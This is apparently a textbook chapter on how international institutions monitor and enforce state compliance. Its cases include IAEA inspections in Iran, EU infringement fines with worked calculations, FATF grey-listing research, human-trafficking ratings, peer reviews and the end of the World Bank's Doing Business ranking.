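Under a 2015 agreement with six other governments, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work in return for sanctions relief. Inspectors could check its enrichment plants and monitor its supply of uranium ore concentrate and its manufacture of centrifuge parts. Iran also provisionally applied the Additional Protocol. If Iran disputed access to an undeclared site, the agreement allowed at most 24 days to settle the dispute. In August 2020, Iran agreed to IAEA visits to two suspicious sites, and inspectors took samples at the first soon afterwards, according to Crisis Group.

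The agreement did not provide for regular monitoring of military bases, including those where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for nuclear weapons. Critics saw this as a serious gap. Coe and Vaynman argue that easy access to the bases could have given the United States targeting information, so Iran might have rejected an agreement that required such access. Cost was a smaller obstacle. The IAEA (2025) estimated that monitoring under the agreement and the Additional Protocol cost €10.4 million a year.

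The United States left the agreement in 2018 and restored its sanctions, and Iran later began to exceed the limits. Inspectors then lost access in stages.

| Date | Event | Effect on monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the rule on early notice of new facilities | No access to undeclared sites or centrifuge workshops |
| June 2022 | Iran removed the cameras and other equipment installed under the 2015 agreement | A permanent gap in records of centrifuges, heavy water and ore concentrate |
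| June 2025 | Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites | The IAEA halted inspections and withdrew its staff |
| November 2025 | Iran ended an agreement with the IAEA, signed in Cairo that September, on resuming inspections | No agreed procedure for returning to the bombed sites |
| February 2026 | Israel and the United States attacked again | The IAEA stopped verification a second time |

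The IAEA (2025) concluded that it could never restore the records lost in 2022. Its inspectors visited Iran's declared facilities almost daily until the bombing of June 2025, so the loss of access in 2021 and 2022 mainly weakened checks on centrifuge production and undeclared work. The agency's report of 31 May 2025 described past nuclear activities that Iran had failed to declare. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* adds that the agency found no evidence of a current illicit programme.

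An enrichment plant at Isfahan shows why early notice matters. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026) reports that Iran told the IAEA about the plant on 12 June 2025 and that inspectors planned to visit on 13 June. The bombing began on the day of the planned visit. Under the rule Iran had abandoned in 2021, it would have had to report the plant when it decided to build it. By November 2026, the agency had still never inspected the plant and did not know its exact location.

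### What the IAEA can still establish

The most detailed public figures come from the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, dated 4 June 2026. The agency estimated that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kg enriched to as much as 60 percent, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. With further enrichment, the more highly enriched portion would be enough for about ten nuclear weapons by the agency's usual yardstick, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*.

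These figures describe the stockpile on the day the bombing began. In June 2026, the IAEA could not say how much enriched uranium Iran still had or where it was, how many centrifuges it had, or whether enrichment had stopped. Commercial satellite images had shown damaged buildings and vehicles near the Isfahan tunnels that had held highly enriched uranium, but not what the vehicles carried. Inspectors had visited the Bushehr nuclear power station on 1–3 June but had no access to Iran's other declared facilities during that reporting period.

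The agency's next reports showed little improvement. On 9 September 2026, its board referred Iran to the Security Council. Inspectors returned to Bushehr in September and October, according to Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a Persian text of the IAEA's report of 13 November. In that report, the agency said it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared nuclear material in peaceful use. The agency lacked the evidence to reach that conclusion, which does not mean it found a diversion. But 17 months had passed since the first attacks, and the traditional goal is to detect the removal of highly enriched uranium within one month.

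Iran has a plausible security reason to refuse inspection. The Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* reports that, as the strikes began in 2025, Iran told the IAEA it had taken "special measures" to protect its nuclear material and would explain them later. Moving uranium to save it from bombs also hides it from inspectors, and outsiders cannot distinguish this from moving it for a weapons programme. A visit to a bombed site would also show what had survived. Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي* reports that in mid-November 2026 an Iranian deputy foreign minister claimed the requested inspections were probably meant to measure the effect of American weapons.

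Security doesn't explain all of Iran's conduct. Iran also seems to be using access as a bargaining chip. Inspectors had returned to many undamaged sites in the autumn of 2025, but Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement on the same day that the IAEA's board passed a resolution critical of Iran. In 2026 it also refused access to the Tehran Research Reactor, which the agency lists as undamaged by the 2025 strikes. On 18 November, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said that Iran was now making the inspectors' return conditional on a wider political settlement. The refusals alone don't show whether Iran is hiding weapons work.

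Governments may suspect inspectors of spying even when the inspectors work for an international agency. Iran accused Grossi of bias after the June 2025 attacks (Alvira, *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*, 2026). By November 2026, the United States was offering $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work. Iran objected that the reward might tempt IAEA inspectors to spy for Washington, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Grossi wrote to Tehran that his staff would try to protect confidential information. Without inspectors, governments have to negotiate from their own intelligence, and Chatham House's *The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement on inspections* (2025) warned that this leaves them with no agreed facts.

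## Giving an independent body authority over states

The IAEA can report that Iran has shut its inspectors out, but it can't punish Iran for doing so. States have given a few international bodies more power. The European Commission, the European Union's executive, can take a member government to court, and the court can fine that government a million euros a day. This is called delegation, which means that states grant authority to a body that can then act without asking each of them.

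### Why governments delegate

Governments delegate some tasks because most of them lack the expertise. Few countries, for example, could maintain the laboratories that analyse traces of plutonium for the IAEA. No treaty covers every case that will come up, and a permanent body can settle the details without reopening talks among dozens of governments. Ministers may also want someone else to take the blame for unpopular decisions, as when a finance minister who has to cut pensions says that the IMF demanded it.

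Delegation can also make a promise more believable. A government that favours open markets today may want to protect an industry before the next election, and its trading partners know this. They have more reason to trust its promise to keep markets open if an independent prosecutor will enforce it. EU governments can sue one another for breaking EU law, but they rarely do. Tallberg (2002), in *Paths to Compliance*, explains that lawsuits are expensive and diplomatically awkward, that the accused government may retaliate, and that governments more readily accept a case brought by a neutral institution.

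The kind of body governments need depends on which of these reasons applies. Those that lack expertise want a body that does what they would do if they knew more, while those that want to bind themselves need one that will refuse them when they change their minds. The political scientist Giandomenico Majone compared the second kind to a trustee, who looks after property without taking orders from the person who handed it over.

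### The controls that states keep

Political scientists analyse delegation with a theory from economics, in which a principal gives a task to an agent. The agent usually knows more about the task and may have different aims, so it can end up doing something other than what the principal wanted. When the agent is an international body, the principal is a group of governments, which have to agree before they can correct it.

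Governments choose who runs the body. In the EU, they nominate the Commission's president, subject to election by the European Parliament, and each proposes one commissioner. The treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government, but a commissioner who wants a second term has a reason to please their home government. Governments also set the budget, and they can weaken the body by leaving it short of staff, which is less embarrassing than abolishing it. They can let courts, auditors or a board of member states review its decisions. They can also give it a narrow mandate. IAEA inspectors, for example, may track nuclear material but have no general right to inspect missiles. Large states can also apply informal pressure.

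These controls are weaker when more governments must agree to overrule the agent. Suppose seven governments would like an inspectorate to make 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 visits a year, and its director wants to make as many as possible. If any four governments can change the number, the director can't go above 8, because at 9 visits four governments would vote for fewer. If a change takes five governments, the limit is 10. If it takes all seven, the director can make 14 visits, because the government that wants 14 will block any cut.

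A unanimity rule has made it hard for member governments to overturn rulings by the EU's Court of Justice. In *Francovich* (1991), the court ruled that a government must compensate people who suffer a loss because it failed to apply EU law. Tallberg points out that member governments had decided against such a sanction. To reverse the ruling, they would have had to amend the EU treaties, which requires every member's consent.

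### Accepting majority decisions

States can also give up their veto without creating an independent body, by pooling authority so that a majority of them can bind the rest. In the Council of the European Union, where national ministers vote on laws, most laws pass if 55 percent of the member states, with 65 percent of the Union's population, vote in favour. In September 2015, the Council voted to move up to 120,000 asylum seekers from the countries where they had arrived to other member states. The plan bound Hungary, Slovakia, Romania and the Czech Republic even though they had voted against it.

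When governments pool authority, each keeps its vote and can trade it for support on something else. A government that delegates to a secretariat or a court has no vote on the individual decision. Pooling also makes enforcement more necessary, because outvoted governments are bound by rules they opposed. Hungary and Poland took in no asylum seekers under the EU's 2015 relocation plan. The Court of Justice ruled in 2020 that they had broken the law, but the plan had expired more than two years earlier.

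### From a complaint to a judgment

The Commission prosecutes governments through infringement proceedings. Many concern directives, EU laws that set a result and leave each government to pass national legislation to achieve it. The Commission finds some breaches itself, for example when a government misses the deadline for that legislation. It learns of others through complaints from citizens, companies and NGOs, and by the 1990s it learned of most suspected breaches this way.

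The European Commission usually talks to a government informally before it opens a case. If that fails, it sends a letter of formal notice describing the suspected breach. In the Commission's *January infringements package*, for instance, Spain and Romania got two months to answer letters about missing reports on wildlife. If the answer doesn't satisfy the Commission, it can send a reasoned opinion, which sets out its legal case and gives a deadline for compliance. After that, it can refer the case to the Court of Justice.

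The judgment states whether the government has broken EU law. The European Commission (2022) explained in a letter to a complainant that in these proceedings the court can't strike down a national law or order the government to pay damages to the victim. The government has to change the law itself. If it doesn't, the Commission can send the government another letter and return to the court to ask for a fine. If a government hasn't reported any legislation implementing a directive, the Commission can ask for a fine at the first referral.

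The fine can be a lump sum for the time the breach has already lasted, a daily penalty until the government complies, or both. The Commission proposes the amounts, and the court sets them.

### Calculating a fine

The Commission calculates the daily penalty by multiplying four numbers:

daily penalty = flat rate × seriousness × duration × country factor.

The European Commission's *Annual update of data used for calculation of financial sanctions* (2026) sets the flat rate at €3,560. Under the method the Commission adopted in 2023, seriousness runs from 1 to 20, depending on the importance of the rule and the harm done, and duration from 1 to 3. The country factor is the country's economic output divided by the average for all members, which gives 0.31 for Hungary and 6.49 for Germany. The factor used to include population too, but in 2024 the court ruled in a case against Poland that a large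 population doesn't necessarily make a country able to pay more.

Suppose that Hungary has ignored a judgment for 600 days, and that the Commission rates seriousness at 10 and duration at 2. It would propose

3,560 × 10 × 2 × 0.31 = €22,072 a day.

Germany would face €462,088 a day for the same breach. For the lump sum, the Commission uses a flat rate of €1,190 and multiplies by the number of days instead of a duration factor. Hungary's lump sum would be 1,190 × 10 × 0.31 × 600 = €2,213,400. If the result had been below Hungary's minimum of €1,030,000, the Commission would have proposed that minimum.

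The European Commission's *Modification of the calculation method for financial sanctions proposed by the Commission* (2025) accepts Downs's point that a penalty must exceed the violator's gain, but none of the four numbers in its formula measures that gain. If the breach saved Hungary €50,000 a day, Hungary would still profit after paying €22,072.

### The fines on Poland and Hungary

The court is usually free to ignore the Commission's figure, and in the largest cases it has gone far beyond the formula.

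| Case | Payment ordered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Poland, Turów coal mine | €500,000 a day from September 2021 | Ended by a settlement in February 2022, after about €68 million |
| Poland, discipline of judges | €1 million a day from the autumn of 2021, then €500,000 from April 2023 | Ended with the final judgment in June 2023, after about €556 million |
| Hungary, asylum law | €200 million and €1 million a day from June 2024 | Still running in early December 2026, at about €1.1 billion |

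The court imposed both Polish fines before reaching a final judgment. While a case is pending, it can order a government to suspend the disputed activity or law, and fine it daily if it refuses. The first case was a rare lawsuit between two member states. The Czech Republic complained that the mine was draining its groundwater, and Poland kept digging despite an order to stop. The second case concerned a disciplinary system that could punish Polish judges for their rulings.

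Poland refused to pay, so the Commission deducted the money from EU funds due to Poland. Poland challenged the deductions, but the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, ruled against it in 2024 and 2025. The method works because the EU pays its members a great deal of money, which most international bodies do not do.

Despite the payments, the mine was still operating when Poland agreed to compensate the Czech Republic. Poland did abolish the disciplinary chamber in 2022, and the court halved the daily payment the following year because Poland had partly complied. But the EU was also withholding tens of billions of euros in pandemic recovery money until Poland changed its judicial system, and that probably mattered more than the fine.

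Hungary prevented most people from applying for asylum and continued to do so after the EU's top court ruled against it in 2020. TRT World's *EU's top court fines Hungary $216M for not following asylum laws* reports that the court called this an "unprecedented and exceptionally serious breach". The Commission had asked for a daily penalty of about €16,400, and the court imposed about sixty times that. Even with the highest ratings for seriousness and duration, the 2026 formula gives only €66,216 a day for Hungary.

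The Commission collects this fine by deduction too. The total had reached €930 million by June 2026, according to the Hungarian newspaper Népszava's *Több mint 300 milliárd forintba került eddig az Orbán-kormány riogatása a menekültekkel*. Viktor Orbán, whose government passed the asylum rules, lost the election that April, but the fine continued under his successor, Péter Magyar. Mediafax's *Premierul Ungariei cere UE să returneze amenzile pentru migrație și fondurile blocate* reports that Magyar asked for the fines back, along with about €2 billion in lost recovery funds. He expected to get the money because the EU's budget requires a unanimous decision. Hungary, as a member of the principal, was thus threatening to use its control over the budget against the agent that was fining it.

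On 2 December 2026, a member of parliament from Magyar's party told Euronews that the Commission could soon end the penalty (*Hungary hopeful of deal to lift EU's €1 million-a-day migration fines*, 2026). By then, Hungary had gone almost two and a half years without satisfying the court. A million euros a day is less than 0.2 percent of the country's economic output, and both governments evidently thought strict border policy was worth at least that much.

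### Help and threats in the same procedure

Few cases come close to a fine. Between 1978 and 2000, the Commission sent the twelve longest-standing members 15,577 letters of formal notice. It issued a reasoned opinion in 38 percent of cases and went to court in 11 percent. Italy's cases reached court most often, at 20 percent, compared with 3 percent for Denmark. From 1997 to 2000, the Commission proposed daily penalties in 21 cases, but the court had to impose only one, on Greece for dumping waste in Crete.

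Tallberg concludes from this record that the managerial and enforcement approaches work best together. The EU pays part of the cost of compliance in poorer regions, gives new members extra time and issues guidance on unclear rules. Early talks clear up misunderstandings. A government that remains unwilling then faces bad publicity, a lawsuit it will probably lose (the Commission wins about 90 percent of its cases) and finally a fine. He calls this a "management-enforcement ladder". The Commission and the government still negotiate at each step, but both know what will happen if they fail to agree. Tallberg also found that when agreements on trade, the environment and human rights gained stronger enforcement, their older methods of persuasion and assistance became more effective.

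National courts provide a second way to enforce EU law. People can rely on many EU rules directly in their own country's courts, and a government finds it harder to defy its own judges than judges in Luxembourg. This depends on national courts being independent, which is one reason Poland's disciplinary system for judges mattered so much to the EU.

The figures support Tallberg's argument only if a closed case usually means the government has complied. Fjelstul and Carrubba point out in *The Politics of International Oversight* that when a dispute ends in private talks, outsiders can't easily tell whether the government gave in or the challenge was dropped. Tallberg's conclusion that breaches in the EU seldom last long also predates the Hungarian asylum case, in which a government reached the last stage of enforcement and still didn't comply.

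### Why the Commission brings fewer cases

The Commission sent 1,952 letters of formal notice in 2004, the year the EU grew from 15 members to 25, and 643 in 2018. Referrals to the court fell from 259 in 2004 to 34 in 2016. Kelemen and Pavone argue in *Where Have the Guardians Gone?* (2022) that the Commission held back on purpose because it needed governments' support.

The Commission both proposes and enforces EU laws, and its proposals need the votes of the governments it prosecutes. Kelemen and Pavone interviewed 24 people, 17 of whom had worked at the Commission. Several recalled that José Manuel Barroso, who became its president in 2004, went to summits hoping to discuss his plans, but national leaders shouted at him about infringement cases instead. His staff stopped new cases in the month before each summit. In 2007, the Commission proposed EU Pilot, which required confidential talks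 before most formal cases. Complainants had no part in these talks, and the Commission's lawyers lost much of their say over which cases went forward. Some officials stopped putting months of work into cases that their superiors might drop for political reasons. Governments liked the system and later sent the Commission a joint letter praising it.

The Commission's explanation is that it settles more disputes early and concentrates on the most serious breaches. In 2025 it opened 552 cases, closed 554 and referred 71 to the court, requesting a fine in 20 of them. Valdis Dombrovskis, the commissioner responsible, said that talks before a formal case had a success rate of 76 percent, according to Eunews (2026). Such a rate is hard to interpret because the Commission's reports on EU Pilot counted the opening of a formal case as a failure, so dropping a complaint without good reason would not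 have lowered the rate.

Kelemen and Pavone also looked for signs of better targeting. The court gives important cases to larger panels of judges, but after 2004 the Commission's cases did not go to larger panels than before. The Commission did not win more often either, although its success rate of 90 percent left little room to improve. Complaints from the public meanwhile reached record levels, so governments had probably not become more law-abiding.

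*What Happened to Centralised Enforcement?* (2026), a chapter in a volume edited by Naurin, Šadl and Zglinski, complicates this account. It finds that the number of new directives passed during a Commission's term explains about 75 percent of the variation in referrals. With fewer directives, governments have fewer deadlines to miss. However, the comparison covers only eight terms, and the two numbers may have fallen for separate reasons. Fewer directives also can't explain why the Commission brought fewer cases based on the EU treaties themselves.

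Excluding the near-automatic cases over missed deadlines, the same chapter finds that almost all the remaining decline was in cases against the 15 older members. Italy went from 92 such referrals in 2004–2009 to 10 in 2019–2024. This fits poorly with Kelemen and Pavone's argument that the Commission became more lenient toward all members. But the newer members had only just joined in 2004, so their referrals had no earlier peak to decline from and might have risen without the Commission's restraint.

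The interviews are good evidence that politics shaped how the Commission handled cases, even allowing for some resentment among lawyers who had lost influence, but they can't show how much of the decline in enforcement politics caused. Waters (2023), in *The EU Commission*, finds that the EU's repeated crises also limited enforcement. As one remedy, Kelemen and Pavone suggest separating the Commission's prosecutors from the officials who need governments' support to pass new laws.

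### Working through others

Many international bodies have no prosecutors and can't impose fines, but they can still influence states through organisations that share their aims. The political scientists Kenneth Abbott, Philipp Genschel, Duncan Snidal and Bernhard Zangl call this orchestration. The international body can't give these organisations orders, so it offers them things they want, such as information, money, official recognition or a place at meetings. The organisations then monitor or assist the states.

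The secretariat of CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, has a small staff and no inspectors to watch smuggling routes. TRAFFIC, an NGO that studies the wildlife trade, runs a database of ivory seizures for the treaty's members, who use its analyses to decide which countries need closer attention. TRAFFIC gains influence and official standing, and the secretariat gains information it couldn't afford to collect. If the two disagreed about priorities, however, the secretariat could do little except withdraw its support. The European Commission also relies on outsiders when it encourages complaints and private lawsuits, and it works with national regulators in many fields, now including AI.

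Orchestration is attractive when a body has few powers and suitable partners already exist. It works badly when no partner has the necessary access. For example, no NGO could have replaced the IAEA's inspectors inside Iran's enrichment plants.

According to Abbott and his colleagues, more competent agents are harder to control, a trade-off that also applies to delegation. Expertise, independence and a good reputation make a body useful, but they also let it resist its principals. Tight control makes the body more obedient but less capable, as when the Commission's lawyers stopped building cases.

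A fishing quota can show the size of the trade-off. Suppose the best quota varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 10,000 tonnes, and only scientists can predict it. If governments fix the quota at the average, their expected squared error, in thousands of tonnes, is 10² = 100. Independent scientists know the best quota but are more cautious than governments and always set it 4,000 tonnes lower, so the error is 4² = 16. Governments could instead appoint more compliant scientists, who go only 1,000 tonnes too low. But if these scientists are less skilled and can remove only half of the variance, the error is 1² + 50 = 51. Governments would do better with the compliant scientists only if the independent ones set quotas more than about 7,000 tonnes from what governments wanted.

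## Peer review, ratings and blacklists

Few international bodies can fine a government, as the European Union's top court can, but almost any can publish an unflattering comparison. The political scientists Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons call regular public ratings and rankings of states "global performance indicators". The organisation that produces an indicator chooses criteria, assesses each state against them and publishes the results side by side. It then relies on other people to impose consequences for a low rating.

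Other governments may think less of a badly rated state or become less willing to do it favours. At home, opposition parties, campaigners and businesses may use the rating to argue for reform. Banks and investors may charge the country more to borrow or take their money elsewhere. It matters which of these groups reacts, because pressure from investors will have little effect on a country that needs no foreign money, and embarrassment is unlikely to move a government that despises its critics.

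### From evaluation to removal from the grey list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. The G7, a group of large rich democracies, created it in 1989. About 40 members write its 40 recommendations. These have no legal force, but more than 200 countries and territories have promised to follow them. The recommendations include making terrorist financing a crime and requiring banks to identify their customers.

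The cycle begins with a mutual evaluation, in which officials from other countries assess a government's laws and how well it applies them. *Do Warnings Change Behavior* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) describes the procedure. FATF staff set a timetable at least six months before the visit, and the country sends the evaluators its laws and other evidence. About five specialists in law, finance and policing then spend around ten working days in the country. At least 27 weeks later, the FATF's members discuss the draft report and decide its final wording. The country receives one set of ratings for its laws and another for results, such as whether the police seize criminals' money.

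Very poor ratings lead to an observation period, usually a year, in which the country can correct the worst problems before the FATF names it publicly. In the previous round of evaluations, failing marks on 20 of the 40 recommendations were enough to start one. If the country makes too little progress, it goes on the grey list, and its government agrees to an action plan with deadlines. The blacklist is for more serious cases, and in October 2026 these were Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, according to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026). The FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, such as restricting financial dealings. For Myanmar, it asks only for closer checks.

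Côte d'Ivoire completed the cycle in about three years. It received a poor evaluation in 2023 and joined the grey list on 25 October 2024. allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026) reports that the country's action plan covered bank supervision, information on who owns companies, and prosecutions. In June 2026, the FATF decided that the country had substantially completed the plan and approved a visit to check that the reforms were working and would last. It removed Côte d'Ivoire from the list on 30 October. At the same meeting, it warned Vietnam, which had been on the grey list since 2023, to make tangible progress by February 2027.

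Grey-listing does not require banks to leave a country. As National Law Review explains, American banks' obligations come from American law, and a grey-listing alone does not require them to do extra checks on every customer with ties to the listed country. Any financial damage therefore depends on how banks choose to respond.

### Faster laws against terrorist financing

Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, argues that banks respond to the FATF's lists strongly enough to change government policy. Banks can face large fines for handling criminal money, but they find it hard to judge which countries are risky, so they use the lists as a guide. Payments to and from a listed country become slower and more expensive. Local banks seldom want stricter regulation, but they then press their government for it to get the country off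 the list.

To test this, Morse followed countries month by month from 2010 to 2015 and compared how quickly listed and unlisted ones criminalized terrorist financing to the FATF's standard. In the article's appendix, she estimates from models covering 137 countries that a listed country without such a law was nine to ten times as likely to adopt one in any given month as a comparable unlisted country. If the monthly chance were 0.5 percent for an unlisted country and nine times that, 4.5 percent, for a listed one, about 26 percent of the unlisted countries and 94 percent of the listed ones would have the law after five years. In a talk on her book *The Bankers' Blacklist*, Morse put the actual figures at about 25 percent and almost 100 percent.

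The estimate combines all the effects of being listed. A listed country also gets an action plan, which may demand this particular law, and regular checks on its progress. It might have passed the law because of the plan, even if no bank had reacted. Morse's evidence for the role of banks is that listing had a larger effect in countries with closer ties to foreign banks, and that officials and bankers described the pressure in interviews. She also matched 12 listed countries with 12 unlisted ones. The two groups had similar levels of democracy and terrorism risk, but matching widened the differences in administrative capacity and domestic credit.

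### Whether money leaves

In her main model, Morse also found that cross-border bank liabilities, which she uses to measure lending by foreign banks, were about 14 percent lower while a country was on the list. When she repeated the analysis with listing dates from 2010–2012 moved back to 2006–2008, before the lists existed in this form, she found no significant effect. This makes it less likely that the listed countries were already losing loans for some other reason.

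Devin Case-Ruchala and Mark Nance challenged the result in 2024. They found that gaps in the economic data had left only 10 of 47 listed countries in Morse's main lending model. When they dropped the control variables to include all 47, the estimated fall in lending shrank to less than 3 percent and was no longer statistically significant. They then analysed data from 2000 to 2020 with a newer method, designed for events that happen to different countries at different times, and found no significant effect on bank lending, foreign direct investment, other investment flows or World Bank aid.

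| Study | Measure | Estimated change after listing |
|---|---|---|
| Morse, main model | Bank lending | about 14% lower |
| Case-Ruchala and Nance, all 47 listed countries | Bank lending | less than 3% lower, not significant |
| Case-Ruchala and Nance, newer method | Bank lending | about 9.5% lower, but anywhere from 35% lower to 26% higher |
| Collin and colleagues (2016) | Number of payments received | 7–10% lower |
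| Lagarda and Verastegui | Banking and capital inflows | lower by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP |

The studies conflict over whether foreign banks lend less to the average listed country. Case-Ruchala and Nance show that Morse's figure of 14 percent depends heavily on which countries are in the sample. But the range from their newer method is wide enough to include her figure, so that test doesn't rule it out. They didn't re-examine her finding that listed countries adopt laws sooner, and they accept that fear of the lists drives reform.

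They attribute this to officials expecting financial harm, whether or not it happens. People they interviewed in the compliance industry described banks using dozens or even hundreds of lists, as well as detailed data on individual customers. A group of 13 global banks has a standard questionnaire for assessing other banks, and none of its 107 questions asks about the FATF's lists. A threat can still work if the people it targets believe it. If a finance minister thinks there is a 50 percent chance of being listed and that listing would cost the country $200 million, a $60 million reform will look worthwhile even if listing would actually cost nothing.

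Domestic politics can strengthen that belief. *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024) reports that businesses and civil society groups have used the threat of economic harm to press governments to comply, while governments have used it to weaken opposition to new laws. In the Philippines, according to Morse, companies that transfer migrant workers' earnings were among those calling for reform.

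The most recent estimates support Morse. Lagarda and Verastegui studied 86 countries, 45 of which had been on the grey list, and found that inflows dropped at the time of listing, mainly in emerging and developing economies. Countries regained only 40 to 70 percent of the loss after removal. The study is still a working paper, and its quarterly data make it hard to separate the effect of a listing from that of other bad news in the same three months. It also misses money that moved to informal channels or digital currencies. Listing probably reduces inflows to some countries, but there is no reliable estimate of its effect on the average country.

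### Laws that are not applied

States find it easier to pass laws against money laundering than to enforce them. Nershi (2024), in *Estimating Money Launderings Costs*, notes that 96 percent of states fully or largely comply with the FATF's requirement to make money laundering a crime. Yet leaked documents have repeatedly shown banks helping customers hide money. One leak, from HSBC's Swiss bank, showed that its staff had helped clients conceal €180.6 billion from tax authorities. In field experiments, researchers posing as suspicious customers wrote to firms and found that many didn't check who they were. Firms in rich countries did particularly badly. Mentioning the FATF's rules by name in some of the messages made no significant difference.

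A published threshold can also encourage governments to reform just to improve their score. Under the old trigger of 20 failing marks, a country with 21 could get below it by passing two easily drafted laws and leaving harder problems alone. The FATF has tried to prevent this by also rating results, which count for more in the new round of evaluations (FATF, 2025). But nobody knows how much money criminals launder, so evaluators have to judge results from indirect signs such as prosecutions and seized assets. Terrorist attacks are easier to count, and Morse reports that they tend to fall after a country adopts a strong law on terrorist financing. She cautions, though, that governments worried about terrorism often take other security measures at the same time.

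Defenders of the lists can reply that a law is still a necessary first step. Police can't investigate terrorist financing where it is legal, and a government will find it harder to extradite someone for an act its own law allows.

### American ratings on human trafficking

Ratings can also influence governments when banks have no reason to pay attention to them. Since 2001, the US State Department has published an annual report that sorts countries into tiers by their efforts against human trafficking. Tier 1 is the best and Tier 3 the worst, and since 2004 there has been a "watch list" just above Tier 3. In *Politics by Number* (2015), Kelley and Simmons found that countries were more likely to make trafficking a crime once they appeared in the report, and also when they were on the watch list.

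They attribute this mainly to social pressure. A Tier 3 rating can cost a country some American aid, but presidents have often waived the penalty, and a place on the watch list carries no immediate penalty. In later work, Kelley drew on leaked American diplomatic cables in which foreign officials worried about their ratings and asked how to improve them. The cables are good evidence that officials care about the ratings, but they don't show that reputation is the only reason. A poor rating from the United States may also signal trouble with a powerful ally. Early reports covered only countries with a significant number of known victims, so a country's first appearance could also reflect a growing problem that its government would have tackled anyway.

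Because one government awards the ratings, its other interests can affect them. In 2015, Reuters reported that the State Department's trafficking analysts had disagreed with its diplomats over the ratings of 17 countries that year and prevailed on only three. Malaysia moved up from Tier 3 while negotiating a trade agreement with Washington. The department denied that politics had influenced the ratings.

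### When governments review one another

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs one of the stricter peer reviews. Its Anti-Bribery Convention, in force since 1999, requires members to prosecute their own companies for bribing foreign officials. Examiners from two other member countries study a country's laws and visit it to meet prosecutors, companies, journalists and campaigners. The members then adopt a public report, which the country under review can't block. Early reviews concentrated on laws, and later ones on whether governments enforce them.

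In 2006, Britain dropped an investigation into arms sales to Saudi Arabia by the defence company BAE Systems, citing national security. Two years later, the reviewers sharply criticised Britain's outdated bribery law and warned that foreign companies and development banks might start checking British firms more carefully. Parliament passed a much stricter law in 2010. The review contributed to the change, but British legal experts had also been calling for reform.

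The reviews may have changed companies' behaviour too. Nathan Jensen and Edmund Malesky surveyed foreign firms in Vietnam, using a technique that hid each firm's answer about bribes. They found that after the OECD began reviewing enforcement in 2010, firms from convention countries bribed less relative to other foreign firms. Enforcement remains uneven. In 2022, the campaign group Transparency International put only two of 47 large exporters, the United States and Switzerland, in its top category for enforcement.

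The United Nations' Universal Periodic Review examines every member state's record on all human rights about once every five years. In a three-and-a-half-hour session, any other government can make recommendations, and the state under review either supports each one or merely "notes" it. The review involves no ratings or penalties. Because every member state takes part, none can complain of being singled out, but the reviewers include friends, enemies and governments with terrible records of their own.

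In *Punishment and Politicization in the International Human Rights Regime* (2022), Rochelle Terman and Joshua Byun found that governments tend to criticise their rivals on subjects that threaten a regime's hold on power, such as political repression, and their allies on safer subjects, such as social policy. A government's allies may therefore give it many recommendations without mentioning its worst abuses. Defenders of the review can point to an earlier study by Terman and Erik Voeten, which found that governments more readily accept recommendations from their strategic partners, but those partners are also the states most inclined to avoid the threatening subjects.

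OECD reviewers have a commercial reason to be tougher on their allies. If a French firm wins a contract with a bribe, its German competitor loses, and the German government will want France to prosecute. Torture in an allied country, by contrast, does not harm the reviewer's own citizens. The convention also imposes one fairly narrow duty, so it is harder for reviewers to avoid the main problem by talking about something else.

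### The end of the Doing Business ranking

The World Bank's *Doing Business* report, first published in 2003, compared how easy governments made it to run a company. It counted, for example, the steps and days needed to register a firm or get a building permit. Doshi, Kelley and Simmons found that governments changed regulations in response to being ranked, and that some reorganised parts of their bureaucracy to improve their rank. Indian politicians expected a better rank to impress voters and investors. India rose from 142nd place in the 2015 edition to 63rd in the 2020 edition.

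In India, the ranking measured conditions only in Delhi and Mumbai, so a reform could raise the country's score without helping firms anywhere else. The ranking also relied on experts' estimates of how long official procedures should take. Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett compared these estimates with surveys of companies in developing countries and found them a poor guide to firms' experience. Where enforcement was weak, a firm with the right connections could get a permit far sooner than the rules implied. The ranking's supporters could reply that it drew political attention to dull administrative obstacles, and that faster company registration helps even if a minister wants it for the publicity.

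Governments also tried to influence the data. In 2021, the law firm WilmerHale reported to the World Bank that staff had altered China's figures for the 2018 edition, raising the country from 85th place to 78th. The firm found that this followed pressure from aides to the bank's president and from Kristalina Georgieva, then its chief executive. At the time, the bank was asking its member governments, including China, for more capital. Georgieva denied wrongdoing. The World Bank cancelled *Doing Business* in September 2021. Its successor, *Business Ready*, has no overall ranking and uses surveys of firms as well as experts.

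### Countries that did not write the standard

Most governments that follow the FATF's standards had no part in writing them. Morse gives the example of Fiji, which might reasonably ask why a small country with little financial crime needs the same laws as a financial centre. Writing reports for evaluators takes staff away from other work, and poorer countries have few to spare. Despite this effort, evaluators rated effectiveness as low in 84 percent of the assessments they made in the world's least developed countries, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*.

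Banks add to the burden when they decide that a small, risky market isn't worth the cost of checking customers. Morse says that Caribbean countries that once had four or five international banks may now have only one, which can charge more, and that at times none would serve Vanuatu or Nauru. The FATF's rules are only part of the reason. Morse (2020), in *International Institutions and Spillover Effects*, found that banking rules adopted after the 2008 financial crisis also unintentionally reduced trade finance in weaker economies.

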